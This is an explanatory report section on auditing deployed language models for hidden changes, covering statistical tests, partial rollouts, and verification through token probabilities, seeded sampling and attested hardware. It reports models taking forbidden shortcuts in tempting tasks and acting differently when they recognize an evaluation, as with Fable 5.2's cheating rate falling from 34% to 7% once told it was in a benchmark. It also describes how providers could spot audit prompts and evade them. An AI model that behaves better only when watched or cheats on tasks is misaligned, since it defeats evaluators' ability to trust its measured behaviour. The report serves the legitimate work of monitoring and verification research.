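Someone with access to the internals would have seen a warning sign, but an ambiguous one. Fine-tuning on correct advice alone caused a shift in the power-seeking reading about twice as large as the additional shift from harmful content, although it did not make the answers on self-interest less aligned. An outsider could also have noticed that the unmodified model almost never used up its token limit before answering, while the version trained on correct advice did so at least once on 30% of the questions, and the version trained only on harmful advice did so on 40%. Counting unfinished responses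 would have shown that the model had changed, but not that it had become more harmful. Kaplan tested this on one small reasoning model, and it is unknown whether reasoning hides drift as well in larger ones.

### Models that recognize a test

A model may also behave differently when it recognizes a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) reports that frontier models can often recognize tests. Like a judge's errors, this effect cancels out when two versions are compared, unless the new version recognizes tests more often or reacts to them more strongly.

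Two releases of Claude Fable may be an example. In November 2026, peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, reported how often each took a forbidden shortcut in a task designed to tempt it. One set of prompts began with an extra line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior:

| Version | Cheating rate without the line | Cheating rate with the line |
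| --- | --- | --- |
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

With the line, an auditor would have measured a 46-point improvement between the versions, compared with 23 points without it. The result comes from a single environment and a few days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative.

Models can behave worse in tests than in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety evaluations and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the evaluations. Stating that the agent was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but stating what the evaluation was testing shifted the results substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the statement was correct. This could explain the effect on Fable 5.2, because the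 added line also indicated what the benchmark measured.

Developers' own documents show that test awareness is growing but not how much it distorts their results. Using internal readings, Anthropic found that awareness of a test shaped a concrete choice by the model in 43% of its automated audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the system card gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect on the model's behavior. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings, and advises reading its results alongside its findings on test awareness.

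Outside evaluators have had the same problem. Fortune's *‘I think you’re testing me’* (2025) reported that Apollo Research could not rule out that Claude Sonnet 4.5's low deception rates came partly from its awareness of the tests. Kaplan cites a later case from the Claude Opus 4.6 system card, where an evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognize the evaluation.

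Kaplan's questions also looked like tests, with two judges rating them 6 out of 7 on average. But answers to the most test-like questions drifted no more or less than answers to the others, so test recognition is unlikely to explain his results. He did not, however, study a model that hides a change on purpose.

An outsider who can't measure a model's internals can still use prompts that resemble ordinary requests. EvalDetectBench measures how easily models recognize a given set of prompts as a test, so she can check her own prompts. If two versions differ on disguised prompts but not on obvious tests, or the reverse, their reaction to testing may have changed.

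### A change that reaches only some requests

A provider may send only a share r of requests to a new version, either during a gradual rollout or to save money. If P is the old response distribution and Q the new one, the auditor samples from the mixture

M = (1 − r)P + rQ

The difference M − P equals r(Q − P), so the mixture differs from the old version only r times as much as the new version does. The squared MMD depends on the square of this difference:

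MMD²(P, M) = r² × MMD²(P, Q)

In the earlier example, the old version answered "yes" 80% of the time and the new one 60%, so the squared distance was 0.08. If only 10% of requests reach the new version, the overall rate of "yes" is 78%. The squared distance is then 0.02² + 0.02² = 0.0008, a hundredth of what it was.

When the distance is small, the chance error of its estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of responses. If the new version answers only a share r of requests, the auditor therefore needs 1/r² times as many responses to keep the same power. At a 10% share, a test that needed 250 responses from each version needs 25,000. The same rule applies to a classifier. If its accuracy is 60% when the new version answers every request, it falls to 51% at a 10% share, and the number of test responses needed rises from about 150 to about 15,450. Anthropic's routing error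 affected 0.8% of requests at first, which would multiply the number of responses needed by more than 15,000.

Cai and colleagues tested the effect on Llama-3 70B and Llama-3.1 70B by mixing responses from the original models and their 8-bit versions. When 20% of the responses came from the 8-bit version, the power of the Hamming test had dropped to about 5%, no better than its false alarm rate. The drop is unsurprising because mixing at 20% reduces the squared distance to a twenty-fifth of its full size.

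The loss is smaller if the substitute sometimes writes responses that the old version almost never would, because the number of these responses falls in proportion to r, not r². API-TAIL exploits this. The simulated gateway audits of Qwen3 8B show a similar pattern. Diverting 30% of requests instead of all of them multiplied the number of queries needed by 3.5 to 4, whereas the r² rule predicts a factor of 11.

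All this assumes that the provider assigns each request to a version at random. If it instead assigns 10% of accounts to the new version, nine out of ten auditors with one account each will find no change, however many prompts they send. An auditor would need 29 accounts for a 95% chance that at least one gets the new version.

A provider could also recognize an audit and answer it with the genuine model. Cai and colleagues point out that this is easiest when the audit uses published benchmarks or questions such as "What model are you?" These prompts reveal little even without such evasion. The models tested could name their family and developer, but gave their size or quantization correctly less than 5% of the time. A false identity in the system prompt made even the family name unreliable. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of general knowledge, 8-bit versions of five models scored within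 half a point of the originals.

### The rank-based uniformity test

Zhu and colleagues designed their test to avoid recognizable prompts. It uses real user requests from WildChat and sends each one only once, so the audit looks much like ordinary traffic. The auditor needs a local copy of the model that the endpoint is supposed to serve, so the test works only on open models. It has five steps:

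1. She sends 100 prompts to the endpoint and gets one response to each.
2. She draws 100 responses to each prompt from the local copy.
3. She gives every response a score called its log-rank. At each position, the local model ranks all tokens from most to least likely, and the score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the tokens in the response. Four tokens with ranks 1, 1, 3 and 2 give (0 + 0 + 1.10 + 0.69)/4 = 0.45.
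4. For each prompt, she calculates where the endpoint's score s_i falls among the m = 100 local scores s_ij:

   R_i = [(number of s_ij below s_i) + U_i × (number of s_ij equal to s_i)] / m

U_i is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. She tests whether the 100 values of R_i are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

If the endpoint serves the same model, its response is simply one more draw from the same distribution and is equally likely to rank anywhere among the local ones. If the endpoint's model uses less likely tokens, the values bunch up near 1. The test measures unevenness with the Cramér–von Mises statistic,

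ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ_i [(2i − 1)/(2n) − R_(i)]²

where n is the number of prompts and R_(i) is the i-th smallest value. The sum compares the sorted values with evenly spaced points.

An audit's responses would cost less than a fifth of a cent at 50 cents per million output tokens, because each response has at most 30 tokens. Most of the work is generating 10,000 responses on the auditor's own hardware.

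Zhu and colleagues compared the rank test with the Hamming test, using 100 requests to the endpoint for each. As in their Hamming results above, the power is an average over all shares of requests sent to the modified model:

| Model | 4-bit: rank test / Hamming test | 8-bit: rank test / Hamming test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 64% / 63% | 13% / 16% |
| Mistral 7B | 59% / 50% | 5% / 9% |
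| Gemma-2 9B | 39% / 21% | 5% / 4% |

The rank test was clearly better for two of the 4-bit models, but neither test could reliably detect 8-bit quantization. Hidden system prompts meant to disable a model's safety training were much easier to detect. The rank test's average power was between 86% and 90% for six combinations of model and prompt, compared with 75% to 82% for the Hamming test. If power rises steadily with the share of affected requests, an average of 86% means the rank test detected the hidden prompt more than half the time once about 30% of requests included it. The rank test also detected fine-tuning on 500 examples within the first pass through the data.

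When Zhu and colleagues ran the same model on a different type of chip, the test raised an alarm in 6% to 9% of trials, slightly more than the intended 5%. For Llama-3.2 3B on two commercial hosts, it raised one in 96% and 99% of trials.

The test reduces each response to one score, so it would miss a change in content that left the distribution of scores the same. Using ordinary prompts hides the test only from a provider that looks for unusual ones. Zhu and colleagues did not try the test against a provider that knows the method and diverts the prompts most likely to expose the change.

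### What a provider's cooperation would add

Token probabilities would help detect mixed traffic as well as small changes. A single request can show which version answered it if the shift in probabilities exceeds the hardware noise, so an auditor would need only about 29 requests for a 95% chance of encountering a version that serves 10% of traffic. Log-probability tracking is also inexpensive. The provider only has to return numbers its software already computes, but Cai and colleagues note that several large providers restricted such features after researchers showed how to reconstruct a model's full logits from them. A provider could also return genuine probabilities only for prompts it recognizes as an audit.

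Another option is to make the random draws repeatable. Most serving software picks a token by adding random noise g_i to each logit ℓ_i and taking the largest sum:

token = argmax_i (ℓ_i + T × g_i)

T is the temperature, and a number called the seed determines the noise. In *DiFR*, a verifier with a trusted copy of the model feeds it the prompt and the provider's response, recreates the noise from the seed, and checks which token the copy would have chosen at each position. More than 98% of tokens match when the provider has run the model correctly. When a token doesn't match, its score is the gap between the two tokens' sums, so a near-tie gets a low score. With 300 tokens, the method distinguished 4-bit quantization from honest variation with an AUC above 0.999.

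The provider has to use an agreed seed and sampling method, and the verifier needs the weights. For a closed model, the company would have to share them with someone it trusts. At a temperature of zero there is no noise to recreate, so anyone can already run this check on hosts of open models. Differences between chips still limit the check. When the honest baseline for Qwen3 30B included two types of chip, a rise in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 was hard to detect.

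*DiFR* also describes a faster check where the provider sends a compressed record of the model's activations with each response. Two tokens are then enough to detect 4-bit quantization. But the check verifies only that the model could have processed the text, not that the model wrote it, because a provider could compute the record for text from any source.

Attested hardware would verify the model without relying on its responses. A trusted execution environment is an isolated part of a processor that can certify which software and weights it is running. Cai and colleagues measured the slowdown on one Nvidia H100 chip serving Llama-3 8B. With 64 simultaneous requests, throughput fell by 3% and the wait for the first token rose from 68 to 79 milliseconds. With one request at a time, throughput fell by 15%.

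The provider would need suitable chips, an attestation service and serving software that outsiders can inspect. It would also have to publish a hash of the weights, or let someone verify one. A hash does not reveal the weights, so a company with a closed model could in principle prove that they are the same as last month. Users would have to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the provider. Cryptographic proofs could remove the need to trust the manufacturer as well, but *DiFR* cites an estimate of about six weeks of computation for a single 2,000-token response from a 13-billion-parameter model.

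Attestation covers only what runs inside the protected environment. If the system prompt or a safety classifier sits outside it, the provider can change the model's behavior without changing the hash. If the hash does change, the auditor still has to sample responses to find out how the new version behaves.
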